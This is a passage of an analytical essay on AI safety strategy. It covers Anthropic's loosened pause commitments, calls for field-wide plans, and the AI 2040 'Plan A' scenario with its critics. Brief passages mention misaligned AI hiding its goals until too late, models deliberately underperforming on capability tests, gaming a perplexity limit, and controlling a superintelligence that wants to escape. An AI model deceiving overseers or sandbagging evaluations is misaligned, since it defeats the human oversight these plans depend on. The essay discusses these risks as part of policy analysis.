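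Still, an imposed strategy would leave companies little choice, and they do choose differently. The institute gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral but not to the other companies it assessed, which compete in much the same market. Its grades aren't neutral, since its chair, Max Tegmark, is a prominent critic of the industry. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral objects that the method penalizes companies that publish their models' weights. But competition alone doesn't easily explain the differences between companies.

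Emergent strategy describes the field as a whole best. People worried about AI started companies, others with the same worry started organizations to test those companies' models, and funders paid for whatever capable people proposed. Anthropic's safety framework became a precedent that other companies copied and legislators then wrote into law. Anthropic had hoped for this, but nobody had the authority to arrange it.

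The field's strategy has emerged with less learning than Mintzberg would like. Honda's salespeople could see within weeks which motorcycles sold. But Campos and Schiff point out that some of the harms the AI safety field fears may appear only in the future, so its members get little useful feedback on which strategies work. They have learned a lot about what companies will agree to, but much less about what would prevent a catastrophe.

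### Could anyone find a pattern in this?

Someone who looks back over 25 years and 115 teams will find a pattern whether or not there is one. Suppose that each of the field's 17 research directions had grown or shrunk every year on the toss of a coin. The chance that at least one would have grown for five years in a row is 42 percent:

1 − (1 − 1/32)<sup>17</sup> = 0.42

A historian could easily write a convincing account of why the field was ready for that direction. The three streams followed here also stand out partly because people had already argued about them.

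One protection is to rely on intentions recorded before the events. The goals METR published in 2023 are better evidence than a 2026 account of "the plan in 2024", whose author already knew how it had turned out. Another is to ask how specific the pattern is. Twelve companies wrote similar frameworks, and the dates show who went first, so chance is a very poor explanation. The growth of testing is also fairly well documented, in both jobs and grants. The evidence for the story about AI companies is weaker, because it rests on three foundings and it is easy to find a pattern in three events.

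Even if a pattern is real, the field may have had little to do with it. A commenter on *The AI people have been right a lot* suggests that AI would have developed in much the same way without the safety movement, because customers don't want a black box and companies would have had to study their models anyway. This is plausible for research that makes products more reliable, but less so for tests of whether a model can help somebody build a biological weapon, because few customers were asking for them.

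### Whether Anthropic meant to race

The dispute over Anthropic in November 2026 was partly about which of these readings applies to the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of a "reckless attempt to amass power", and treats the race as the company's own choice and safety as its advertising. More than 1,000 people signed the statement within a week.

When it changed its policy, Anthropic said that competition left it no better option. If it slowed down alone, less careful developers might take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research and influence what happens. This argument could still be true even though almost any company could use it to justify almost anything. Williams and Freund agree that the problem is real and say Anthropic should therefore push harder for regulation that would bind everyone.

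The signers also say that Anthropic "quietly weakened its safety pledges". This criticism is unfair to the February 2026 change, which the company announced and explained, and which Karnofsky defended at length. It is fairer to an earlier change. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, also let it do so if a competitor was about to reach a danger level without equivalent safeguards. This exception was in a footnote, and many people still believed that the promise to pause was firm.

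The third version also dropped the threshold for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company had promised that once a model reached that threshold, it would make a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The remaining threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is much higher, and Anthropic no longer promises to make such a case when a model reaches it.

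Intentions also differed among the people who helped Anthropic succeed. Those who followed the plan of 2024 wanted the company to be competitive, and it is. They also hoped its commitments would slow things down when the danger grew, but that hope went unrealized. An employee who joined because of those commitments has grounds to feel misled, even though one who joined to make the company competitive may be satisfied.

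Outsiders can't determine what Anthropic's founders privately wanted. The company kept some expensive safeguards but gave up the pause before it could do the company much harm. That is what one would expect from either a sincere company under pressure or an ambitious one that wanted to appear responsible. The new risk reports may eventually provide better evidence. If Anthropic releases a model that it considers highly dangerous, it has promised to explain in these reports how the model compares with its competitors' models and what it did to persuade governments to act.

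## The complaint that nobody has a plan for AI safety

If the AI safety field's strategy mostly emerged, people who complain that nobody has a plan for AI safety have a point. But they can mean at least four things, and a central plan would fix only one of them.

| Complaint | What would answer it | Can people working separately supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Too few people work on the problem | More researchers and money | Yes, and to a large extent they have |
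| AI companies publish no detailed plans | Disclosure by the companies | They can criticize plans and draft their own, but can't make a company publish |
| Nobody can say what success would look like | Detailed pictures of a good outcome, and a way to choose between them | They can supply the pictures, but not the choice |
| The field has no shared plan from start to finish | A plan that most of the field accepts, or a good way of doing without one | Disputed |

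### Too few people

The complaint that too few people work on AI safety dates mostly from 2023. About 300 people then worked full time on technical AI safety, out of perhaps 100,000 machine learning researchers. About seven of OpenAI's roughly 400 employees were on the team trying to align superhuman AI, or get it to do what people intend. One critic wanted billion-dollar projects on the scale of the moon landing.

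By September 2025 the number of technical AI safety staff had roughly doubled, and funders expect to give $1.85 billion in 2026. No central authority assigned the staff or set the budget, so separate efforts can address this complaint. The ratio of safety staff to other AI staff may have improved less than the headcount, since AI companies have been hiring too.

The critic was just as worried about what the 300 people were doing. Some of their research was far removed from real AI models, and some of it relied on human supervisors who would eventually be unable to follow what the AI was doing. Hiring more people doesn't fix either problem, and it could do harm if alignment turns out to be impossible, because a growing field would reassure companies and governments that somebody was dealing with the problem.

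### What the companies have published

In January 2025, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research thought AI could plausibly replace a top researcher at an AI company by 2027. He imagined a company telling him that it expected this and would carry out any plan he gave it that caused no more than three months' delay. He had some suggestions, but thought they were far from sufficient. Models were becoming so capable, he wrote, that "acting without a clear plan is irresponsible".

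He asked the companies to publish detailed plans, leaving out any secrets, so that governments, academics and others could improve them. He thought safety frameworks like Anthropic's had helped but weren't detailed enough. When a company promises to have safeguards ready at a certain level of capability, outsiders still don't know who will build them or what the company will do if they fail.

Hobbhahn's own plan had two layers. The first contained measures he thought every company needed, such as keeping a model's written reasoning readable, monitoring its actions and protecting its weights. The second contained further improvements, such as research into how models work internally. He compared the whole plan to adding brakes to a car without even considering seatbelts.

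The response to his post shows, in a small way, why publishing helps. One commenter objected that Hobbhahn had made every item in the first layer sound necessary to avoid catastrophe. Hobbhahn conceded that he meant the risk would be higher than he was willing to accept. Another commenter pointed out that the plan assumed governments wouldn't react in time, so it left out any work that might get them to react. Hobbhahn said he would love to see a plan built around governments instead.

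AI companies do have a plan in outline. According to the podcast episode *Every AI Company's Safety Plan is 'Use AI to Make AI Safe'*, with the AI researcher and former grantmaker Ajeya Cotra, all the major companies intend to use powerful AI to work out how to make powerful AI safe. Google published a long technical version of this plan in April 2025.

Outsiders can also draft plans for a company. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* does this for an invented developer called Magma, which is within a few months of the leading companies and expects AI research to become easy to automate within three years. Magma doesn't know how hard it will be to make AI safe, which makes an immediate shutdown less attractive to it. A real company could borrow much of the plan, but outsiders can't tell how well the assumptions fit that company, and they can't commit its staff to anything. Managers who would rather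 not publish their plans will do so only if a law requires it. Laws in California, New York and the EU partly do this by requiring published frameworks.

### A picture of success

Scott Alexander (2026) complained more broadly in *Introducing Plan A* that most suggestions for dealing with AI amounted to regulating a little more, regulating a little less, or reacting to events. He didn't expect this to be enough, because anyone who regulates or reacts needs to know what they are aiming for, and "people can't even visualize what AI going well could look like".

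Alexander was introducing *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project. He had written a small part of it, so he wasn't a neutral reviewer. He wants people to treat it as a minimum standard. When a politician proposes banning data centres, cutting safety rules to compete with China or retraining workers, he wants voters to ask how the politician expects things to end up and whether that would be as good as Plan A. He also cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens in crises and favours whoever has a plausible plan ready.

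Lindblom would have disagreed that every reform needs a final goal. A retraining programme, like the pensions in his example, can help people even if its supporters disagree about what it should lead to. Alexander's demand is more reasonable for steps that would be hard to reverse, such as handing control of weapons to AI systems. Someone who proposes that should be able to describe the world they expect afterwards.

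People working separately are well placed to write competing descriptions of what success would look like, since nobody needs permission to write one. But they have no right to choose one for everybody else, and a vote within the AI safety field wouldn't give them that right.

### One plan for the whole field

The complaint closest to Ansoff's thinking is that the field has no single plan for getting from the present to safe AI. In 2025 a newcomer with a background in business strategy argued for such a plan on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where many people in AI safety discuss their priorities. The newcomer had asked about 30 people at a conference what the grand plan was and found no consensus. Many of them did impressive work without thinking much about how it fitted into anything larger.

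The newcomer proposed testing any project by asking whether AI would be safe if the project succeeded completely. Suppose Redwood Research found a way to control even a superintelligence that wanted to escape. Somebody would still have to get every developer to use the method. Or suppose the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university research group, discovered a training method that solved alignment. OpenAI might have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars retraining its models, and Google might need two or three years of research to adopt the method. Even if the United States and China agreed to stop racing, somebody would have to check that they kept their word and that nobody else went ahead.

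All three examples lack enforcement. Holden Karnofsky wrote about this problem in December 2022, and the newcomer was surprised that it hadn't become a bigger part of the field's work since then.

Hardly any single project could pass the test, just as a good lock can't make a house safe if the windows are open. The test works much better on a whole set of projects. If all the projects now under way could succeed without making AI safe, something is missing, and people should want to know what it is.

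The proposal also compares researchers to a craftsperson who hears that a community centre is being built and spends months carving a beautiful door for it, but the building turns out to be an open-air pavilion with no walls. A whole team could have coordinated perfectly on making the door without noticing that the building didn't need one.

The story is a good warning against coordinating only with one's neighbours, but it depends on an architect who already knows that the building has no walls. Nobody has that kind of knowledge about what AI safety will require, and an early plan might persuade people to stop work that later turns out to be needed.

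The newcomer's draft plan was to solve four problems (misalignment, misuse, runaway superintelligence and accidents) and enforce the solutions worldwide. It was deliberately rough, because the newcomer was arguing for having a plan, not for this particular one. The plan would be on one prominent page, where people could expand each part for more detail, and it would be revised continually. Knowledgeable people would debate and vote on each disagreement, and the results on the details would be used to update the main plan. An archive would record the reasons. Critics would ideally propose a better alternative, so that the best plan so far stayed in place until somebody improved on it.

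The document would also need to define success. The newcomer suggested reducing the risk of extinction from AI to 1 in 14 million per century, a figure taken from the chance of a fatal crash on an airline flight. But the newcomer noticed that, with about 35 million flights a year, that rate still means two or three fatal crashes annually, while a single extinction would be permanent. It is also unclear whether a flight corresponds to each new model or to each time somebody uses one. Thinking about the number still led to the useful idea that people could reduce the number of dangerous occasions as well as the danger of each.

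Some people think it would be better to have no plan, because an early plan could draw money and talent away from an odd idea that would have worked. The newcomer replied that if most people agree, they should make that the plan. They could try many things for, say, two years and then concentrate on whatever had worked best.

This answer is partly a matter of definition, since nobody can object to having a plan if leaving everyone alone counts as one. The two-year limit does add a set time to compare results. But somebody would then have to decide what had worked best, and researchers who disagreed could carry on as before.

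The rule about bringing an alternative can also lead people to dismiss good criticism. A critic who shows that a plan would make things worse has given people a good reason to stop, even without a replacement. The newcomer thought a flawed plan was better than none because its flaws would attract people to fix them. That may be true of a plan with a gap, but not of one that speeds up a race.

### Plans that depend on everything going right

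A single plan can also fail because it has too many steps. Dickens (2026), in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, lists eight conditions that must all hold for Google's plan to work, though he thinks it is the best plan from any leading AI company. Suppose each condition has a 90 percent chance of holding and they are independent. The chance that all eight hold is only 43 percent:

0.9<sup>8</sup> = 0.43

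Dickens would prefer several measures that cover for one another. If there were three, each with a 60 percent chance of working, and any one of them were enough, the chance that at least one works would be 94 percent:

1 − 0.4<sup>3</sup> = 0.94

This second calculation is just as idealized as the first. If all three measures relied on the same assumption, they could fail together, and the chance would fall back towards 60 percent.

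Groups that work separately can produce this sort of breadth without planning to, as long as their assumptions differ. If every major AI company is counting on AI to make AI safe, their approaches vary much less than one would expect from the number of companies. A shared list of each group's assumptions would make this easier to see.

### Contributions that others can build on

In March 2026, Chris Leong, who helped run the Sydney AI Safety Fellowship, argued against a central plan in *Path to Victory* (Leong, 2026). He wrote that a central authority for AI safety is "not going to happen" and would probably make things worse if it did. In a footnote, he said he hadn't read Hayek but had heard that these were Hayek's kind of arguments.

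Leong had attended a retreat where people tried to define a closely related problem and failed because they saw it differently. He thought exact agreement might even be harmful, because a group that settled on one definition could easily overlook a danger that the definition left out. He suggested that most people choose one thing they can do well and produce something others can build on, such as information or resources. A few people would take what he calls "heroic responsibility" for the whole problem, look for the most important gaps, and combine other people's work into plans.

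For this to work, people must be honest about what they haven't covered, so that nobody mistakes a gap for finished work. Leong also wants them to review their choices, but only occasionally. Someone who has just changed direction should be slower to do it again.

He asked ChatGPT for criticisms and printed four of them below the article. One was that heroic responsibility flatters people who overestimate their judgment, which is dangerous when one person's mistake can harm everyone. Another was that people with different definitions of the problem may obstruct one another as well as leave gaps. A third was that honesty is a weak remedy for false coverage, because people benefit from appearing to have a subject under control. Independent reviews and public criteria for what counts as "covered" would work better.

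The last criticism was that Leong had overlooked the options between central command and leaving people to find their own roles. Organizations can agree on common tests, review one another's projects and divide up some of the work without obeying a single planner. This seems right, and Leong could accept it without giving up much of the argument.

A commenter, writing with help from Claude, complained that readers could follow all of Leong's advice and still not know what to do about AI. Leong conceded that "meta-plan" might be a more precise term. He had some sympathy for another criticism, that his plan would have been a solid one for the world of 2022.

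Leong credits Jay Bailey with a distinction between walls and bridges. Each extra block makes a wall a little better, but a bridge is useless until the last section is in place. Leong's approach suits walls, such as a growing collection of safety tests. Enforcing a safety method on every developer is more like building a bridge, because a single developer who ignores the method could cause a disaster.

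### Problems that block many plans

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has a way to choose work without knowing which plan will win. In *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets*, from October 2022, he compares a teenager who wants to be a doctor with somebody in 1940 who wants to build an amplifier from solid materials instead of vacuum tubes. The teenager can follow well-known steps, but the inventor has none to follow because nobody has done it, and the first attempts will probably fail for unexpected reasons.

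Wentworth advises the inventor to sketch several plans and look for *robust bottlenecks*, problems that would hold up many of them. Fast prototyping and instruments that show what happens inside a material would help with almost any design. The plans are then predictions of how things might go, and the inventor can drop one without losing much work.

*So You Want to Make Marginal Progress* illustrates the same idea with seven friends planning a drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles without online maps. While Alice works out the main route, one friend studies the roads between two coastal towns, and another finds a gas station there. Alice then chooses Interstate 5, which runs inland, so both friends' work is useless. The friend who bought snacks has helped regardless of the route, and so has the one who noticed that only a couple of easy ways led through the mountains north of Los Angeles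 and worked out how to reach the hotel from each.

Wentworth concluded that a small contribution has to fit whatever solves the main problem, or it will probably be "completely worthless". Commenters objected that medicine, mechanical engineering and computer chess have all advanced through many small improvements. He replied that small improvements are enough only once a field has solved its central problems, and that AI safety hasn't. Another commenter argued that a group can benefit from trying many things even if much of the work is wasted, because nobody can tell beforehand which piece will matter. Wentworth thought people could often tell if they were honest with themselves.

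He accepted one exception. Someone who thinks there is a 65 percent chance of taking Interstate 5 can sensibly look for a gas station on it. His advice is for people who don't yet know what the main routes are. A later commenter added two roles to the story. One friend looks for stopgaps to hold off disaster until Alice has finished, and another tries to persuade everybody to cancel or at least postpone the trip. Campaigners who want to pause AI development are trying to get the trip postponed.

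Wentworth's own work shows how this can help. He originally planned to get AI systems to pursue human values, but later decided that it was probably better to aim for systems that accept correction. His research hardly changed, because he was studying how minds form general concepts, and he thought both plans required understanding that. In *The Plan*, Wentworth (2025) still describes his plan as one from the middle of a range of possibilities, and he is still working mainly on the same problem.

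Wentworth's research programme may have survived every change of plan because he chose it well, or because no result could end it. His outside evidence is that two other prominent researchers had moved towards similar questions, but this is less convincing because researchers in this small field read one another's work. One commenter on his 2025 update saw little progress and thought he was building a general theory from too few examples.

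### A plan or a map

BlueDot Impact's *What Makes a Good AI Safety Plan* defines a plan as a set of actions that answers "who does what, when, how and why?" People can do different things, but their actions must complement one another. A map only shows what would have to happen for AI to be safe, what people are already doing and where the gaps are. People then decide for themselves what to do about it.

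| What has to happen | What a map might show | What a plan would add |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers find a way to control a capable model | Several teams are working on it | Which team tries which method, and by when |
| Every developer uses it | Few people are working on it | Who drafts the rule, and which governments adopt it |
| Somebody catches developers who don't | Nobody has a reliable method | Who inspects them, and what happens to those who refuse |

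A map of the field would give the newcomer much of what they wanted. It would show the door maker that there were no walls, and funders that enforcement was short of people. Dickens has done some of this mapping in a review that looked for important projects deserving more attention. He reports, for example, that less than 5 percent of AI safety resources go to work on AI that takes animals' interests into account.

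That example also shows why a map can't be neutral. Someone who thinks AI safety is only about human survival won't see a gap there. A useful map would therefore have to record which view of the problem makes something a gap. People could then share the map without first agreeing on what matters most, whereas adopting a single plan would require that agreement.

A map is probably enough for the first row of the table, because researchers can use it to see where others are working and choose something else. It isn't enough for the other two rows. Volunteers can draft a rule or invent a way to detect secret training runs, but the developers who most need inspecting are the least likely to volunteer for it.

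## Detailed plans for advanced AI and their critics

Only governments can inspect an AI developer that doesn't want inspectors. On July 9, 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, the most detailed plan so far for how governments might do this. It is a recommendation, not a prediction, and its subtitle is "The least bad plan we currently know of".

### From an agreement to a handover

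The plan takes the form of a story that runs from 2027 to 2040. Its authors assume that, if governments did nothing, AI would surpass the best human experts in every field, or become superintelligent, in about 2030. In the story, an American president proposes a joint slowdown in 2029 and China accepts. Chinese leaders are worried about unemployment, unrest and rogue AI, and about what the United States might do to them if it built superintelligence first. The two governments still don't trust each other, so much of the plan is about how each can check on the other. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, a consultant's guide for business readers, goes through the main steps:

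1. Governments locate the chips. Companies declare their large purchases and sales, starting with anyone who has bought the equivalent of more than 10,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip. After a year of inspections, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent of AI computing power.
2. Meanwhile, all new training stops. People can still use existing models, and each country installs devices in the other's data centres to confirm that nobody is training new ones.
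3. In 2030 research resumes in public. Developers publish almost everything about how they train their models, but customers' conversations stay private.
4. Over the next five years, AI becomes more capable in stages, as developers satisfy regulators that it is safe to continue.
5. In 2035, when AI matches top human experts in every field, developers stop making it more capable and work on alignment.
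6. In 2040 regulators begin to relax the limits. People hand so many institutions over to AI systems that they could no longer shut everything down, and development towards superintelligence resumes.

The dates aren't binding. According to an interview with Kokotajlo published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), the pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* explains that each country would regulate its own companies instead of relying on a world regulator. Countries would see each other's rules and negotiate until the rules matched.

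Thomas Larsen, the lead author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that he wanted development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". Even so, in the scenario the American economy grows by about 50 percent in 2032, and by 2037 only 8 percent of Americans have paid work. Hamamoto reports that James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, seriously doubted that any realistic scenario included such growth. The authors are uncertain about the figures too. The promised dividend to citizens, which is supposed to keep voters happy while their jobs disappear, depends on these figures, but the case for inspecting chips doesn't.

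### The authors' own odds

In a supplement to the plan, Eli Lifland, one of the six authors, compared it with the other courses the United States might take from early 2029. The table gives his estimates of whether people would avoid a takeover by misaligned AI. The last column gives the range of five authors' estimates of how likely each course is.

| Plan | What happens | Chance of avoiding takeover | Odds that it happens |
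|---|---|---|---|
| A | The United States and China agree to slow down | 72% | 3–15% |
| B | The United States sabotages China's projects to gain time | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Domestic regulation slows American companies | 45% | 8–25% |
| C | The leading company spends part of its lead on safety | 40% | 10–20% |
| D | Companies race at nearly full speed | 25% | 25–50% |

Lifland wrote that he was "very much not confident" in the exact numbers. Rodriguez and Cox give 5 to 20 percent for Plan A or anything like it.

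The agreement might also fail after it starts. In the authors' analysis, as Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports it, there is about a 48 percent chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Combining this with the odds in the table gives roughly a 2 to 8 percent chance that governments make the deal and keep it working for a decade:

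0.03 × 0.52 ≈ 0.02

0.15 × 0.52 ≈ 0.08

Friedman argues that a scenario meant to test a policy can't just assume the political change that the policy needs. This is a good objection to calling the story a test. Writing out the details can show whether the inspections would work once both presidents wanted them, but not how to make the presidents want them. A commenter on the announcement thought that most politicians don't connect AI with China, and that an American government frightened enough to act might simply take over the AI companies.

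An unlikely agreement can still be worth recommending if campaigning for it also makes weaker measures more likely. The authors have since proposed several measures that need no treaty, including a rule that companies may automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee in September that the leading companies use about half their computing power for AI research, and recommended cutting this to around 10 percent.

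### Krier's objection to a big plan

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind and used to work for the British government, published nine objections to Plan A. The most important is that the plan "bakes in too much" and leaves little room for trial and error. He wrote that government strategies usually keep options open, whereas Plan A is closer to a step-by-step guide worked out from first principles. He thinks such a guide may be fine for a narrow question but not for AI and the whole economy.

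Krier supports precautions against a few particular dangers, such as biological weapons, but for most other dangers he would rely on muddling through. He points out that outside audits, tests for dangerous abilities and several other parts of Plan A are already under way without a grand agreement. He also thinks that people learn about AI by building it, and that if developers had stopped at GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, we would know far less about making AI safe.

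*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answered that "the exact opposite is true". It said the plan allows ten more years to experiment on AI, study how it works and try out different regulations. Private companies would look for their own solutions to alignment, while regulators would ban only the most obviously dangerous kinds of research. The plan also aims for AI to become about as capable as people can safely control before the long pause, so the GPT-2 example doesn't count against it.

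They were right that Krier had misread them in places. He quoted their remark that nobody has the authority to regulate AI worldwide as if they wanted someone to have that authority, but they had listed its absence as a constraint on the plan. But they were too quick to call his main objection a misrepresentation. As one commenter pointed out, forcing companies to publish their research might give regulators more room to adjust later, but it is a very large change to make at the start, and someone could fairly think that it settles too much in advance.

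In Plan A, the inspections and the first training pause are close to a planned strategy, while the search for alignment methods is closer to an umbrella strategy.

### Freedom or time

Krier and the paper both favor letting people learn by trial and error, but they disagree about what would allow it. Krier thinks people need freedom from a comprehensive plan, while the paper argues that they need time and that only an agreement can secure it.

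Much of this depends on how fast AI would advance without Plan A. Lifland expects that in a race, AI would go from being able to automate coding to being able to take over in about a year, compared with about six years under Plan A. Suppose researchers need six months to try a safety method, find out what is wrong with it and fix it. They could make two attempts during the race and twelve under Plan A. But if the same progress would take 20 years without any agreement, they could make 40 attempts, and the plan's restrictions would mostly hinder them.

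Krier doesn't expect a sudden, uncontrollable leap. The reply to him doesn't predict one either, but smooth progress over months or years. Even a smooth rise would be too fast for most legislatures to keep up with if it lasted only a year.

Researchers also wouldn't be free to try whatever seems safest if there were no plan. The paper argues that companies in a race choose what the market wants, and Anthropic's reasons for giving up its promise to pause support this claim. Krier could answer that regulators face pressures too, and that a regulator's mistake is harder to escape than one company's.

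More time wouldn't necessarily solve one problem with the argument. Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez that a capable, misaligned AI might hide what it wants, which would produce "failures that only become apparent and obvious after it's too late". Researchers could make twelve attempts and wrongly conclude each time that they had succeeded. The extra years would therefore help mainly if researchers used them to learn how to detect deception. In the story, researchers have reliable lie detectors for AI by 2037. Bayesian Investor's *Plan A, by AI-2040* (2026), a mostly favourable review, gives this about a 70 percent chance of happening in time.

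Trial and error without a plan has the same weakness, and people have less time to overcome it. Like Lindblom's small steps, it therefore suits harms that people notice quickly.

### How much power governments would get

Krier also worried about giving governments the means to monitor research and shut down most training. He thought the plan focused on the danger of powerful companies, even though governments had committed most of the worst abuses in history. He wrote that the inspections would catch a country that cheated on the agreement but not officials who abused their new powers.

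The authors replied that the American government can already do most of this. The president could use the Defense Production Act, which allows the government to direct private industry, or use export controls to stop a company from releasing a model. Under Plan A, the public and foreign governments could at least see what was happening.

This reply is only partly convincing. Another commenter noted that a government uses up a lot of political capital when it exercises such powers, and that it might lose in court. A permanent inspection system would make some of these powers much easier to use. One author later accepted that involving governments more would be a drawback if governments misused their role. Publishing research might limit such abuse, but only in countries where people can safely complain about what they read.

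### Dry tinder

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, thinks the agreement could make a later race more dangerous. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he compares unused capabilities to dry tinder. While the agreement lasts, the world keeps building chips and learns about powerful software techniques that developers aren't allowed to use. More companies and countries also gain the means to use those techniques. If one project secretly broke the rules, it might have superintelligence within a week. Anyone who feared this would be tempted to break the rules first.

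The proposed solution is *mutually assured compute destruction*. The United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia, and China would put its own in Canada, so that each country's chips were within reach of its rival. American chips would also need regular encrypted permission from China to keep running. If either country caught the other cheating, it would destroy the other's data centres. This gives both countries a reason not to cheat, but it relies on them noticing any cheating within a week, which isn't long.

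Bayesian Investor argues instead that the danger depends less on how fast AI improves than on how well people understand alignment when the race begins. If so, a few years of research under the agreement could make up for a faster race afterward.

Whether the tinder is a reason to reject the plan depends on how dangerous the present race is. Suppose the agreement has the 48 percent chance of failing that Friedman reports. A pessimist might put the risk of disaster at 75 percent in an ordinary race and 15 percent under a lasting agreement. Even if every failed agreement ended in disaster, the plan would still be the better choice:

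0.52 × 0.15 + 0.48 × 1 = 0.56

An optimist might put the two risks at 10 percent and 2 percent. The plan would then be worse than the race if a failed agreement carried more than about a 19 percent risk:

0.52 × 0.02 + 0.48 × 0.19 = 0.10

The optimist therefore has much more reason than the pessimist to worry about the tinder.

The authors take seriously an alternative, Plan S, in which governments halt the development of more capable AI. They say it might be better than Plan A, and it is simpler, so regulators would be less likely to get it wrong. But they expect that even a well-run halt "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so" (quoted by hardlyworking1 in *Executive summary*). The world would then be racing again with less safety research completed. Davidson's argument makes this choice harder, because the progress that Plan A allows in the meantime would add to the tinder.

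### Stories, deals and secrets

Krier credits Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, with a criticism of scenarios in general. They blend what is true, what their writers expect and what their writers want, and their detail can make them seem more coherent than they are. The authors wished they had done better at distinguishing these, and had written a separate list of their assumptions to help. They still think every other way of recommending AI policy is worse, because most policy papers avoid saying anything definite about the future. They also found that writing the story exposed contradictions between ideas they liked. This is useful, but a consistent story can still be wrong about China.

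In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz expects most people to skip the details and reduce the plan to a few sentences about steps such as slowing down, making a deal with China and monitoring computing power. Those sentences specify much less than the full plan does, so a politician could support them and keep most of the freedom that Krier wants.

The blogger 1a3orn, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, separates two objections that critics often treat as one. The first is that trying to carry out the plan would fail to achieve what its authors want, and the second is that it would destroy things 1a3orn cares about. The plan's authors called this criticism constructive. Their own estimates already allow for the first objection, with the agreement failing about half the time. Better estimates wouldn't settle the second, because people can agree on what the plan would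 do and still disagree about whether it is worth the loss.

*AI 2040* favours reversible progress, and favours relying on more chips over better algorithms, since people can switch off a data centre but can't make everyone forget an algorithm. A reader on the Alignment Forum used the same reasoning to criticise the plan, arguing that governments can't take back published research, so anyone unsure about the right policy should prefer a plan that people can amend later. This seems right, and it is the best example of the plan fixing too much. One author said in the comments on the response to Krier that complete openness isn't essential and that less open versions are compatible with Plan A. Governments could start with one of those and publish more later.

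### Limits that companies agree among themselves

In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a much simpler plan. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far their systems may surpass people, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before it went past a limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather go without superintelligence than give up human control.

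One variant in *5 Plan A scenarios* is similar. Outside evaluators work at every company that could build highly capable AI, and training stops if a model reaches a set level of ability, which rises as safety methods improve. As with any if-then commitment, though, a company could make its model do badly on the tests, or the model could do so on its own.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using *perplexity* as the measure, which is how badly a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>N</sub> to the N words that actually come next, its perplexity is

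(p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × … × p<sub>N</sub>)<sup>−1/N</sup>

For three words with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. This means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so the companies would agree on a minimum perplexity. Perplexity can still distinguish between models that would get every exam question right.

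Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate on the idea, but thought perplexity was a poor measure. He argued that it misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for completing tasks.

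Suppose two companies start with identical models and one spends months rewarding its model for writing good software. That model could become much more capable without predicting ordinary text any better. A company close to the limit would therefore put its money into this kind of training, which can also teach a model to cheat. The company might even make its model slightly worse at predicting text to appear within the limit.

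Kaplan's objections are about the measure, and companies could still agree on limits if they found a better one. They might set a threshold on each of several measures, so that a model reached the limit when it met any one of them. Neither company is a neutral judge, because each can work out which measure would slow its rivals most.

### Who may change the rules

The table compares the proposals by what they settle beforehand and who could alter them.

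| Proposal | Fixed in advance | Left open | Who may revise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Chip inspections, public research, a pause near top human ability | Alignment methods, national rules, the length of the pause | The governments in the agreement, chiefly the United States and China |
| Plan S | A halt to more capable AI | When and how to resume | The same governments |
| Domestic limits | What American companies may do with their computing power or newest models | Alignment methods, and what other countries do | The American government |
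| Altman and Brockman's limits | A duty to show safeguards before passing each limit | The limits, the measure and the safeguards | The companies that agree to them |
| Krier's trial and error | Precautions against a few dangers, such as biological weapons | Nearly everything else | Companies, customers, courts and legislatures, each for their own part |

Plan A decides the most in advance, and its rules would be the hardest to correct because two rival governments would have to agree on any change. That requirement would also protect the rules from a company that wants to weaken them, but it wouldn't prevent a government from leaving the agreement. The companies could correct Altman and Brockman's limits much faster, but unless a law or an outside body stopped them, they could also loosen those limits just as fast when a competitor caught up. Krier's approach lets people change course without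 anyone's permission, but it also leaves a developer free to make an irreversible mistake.
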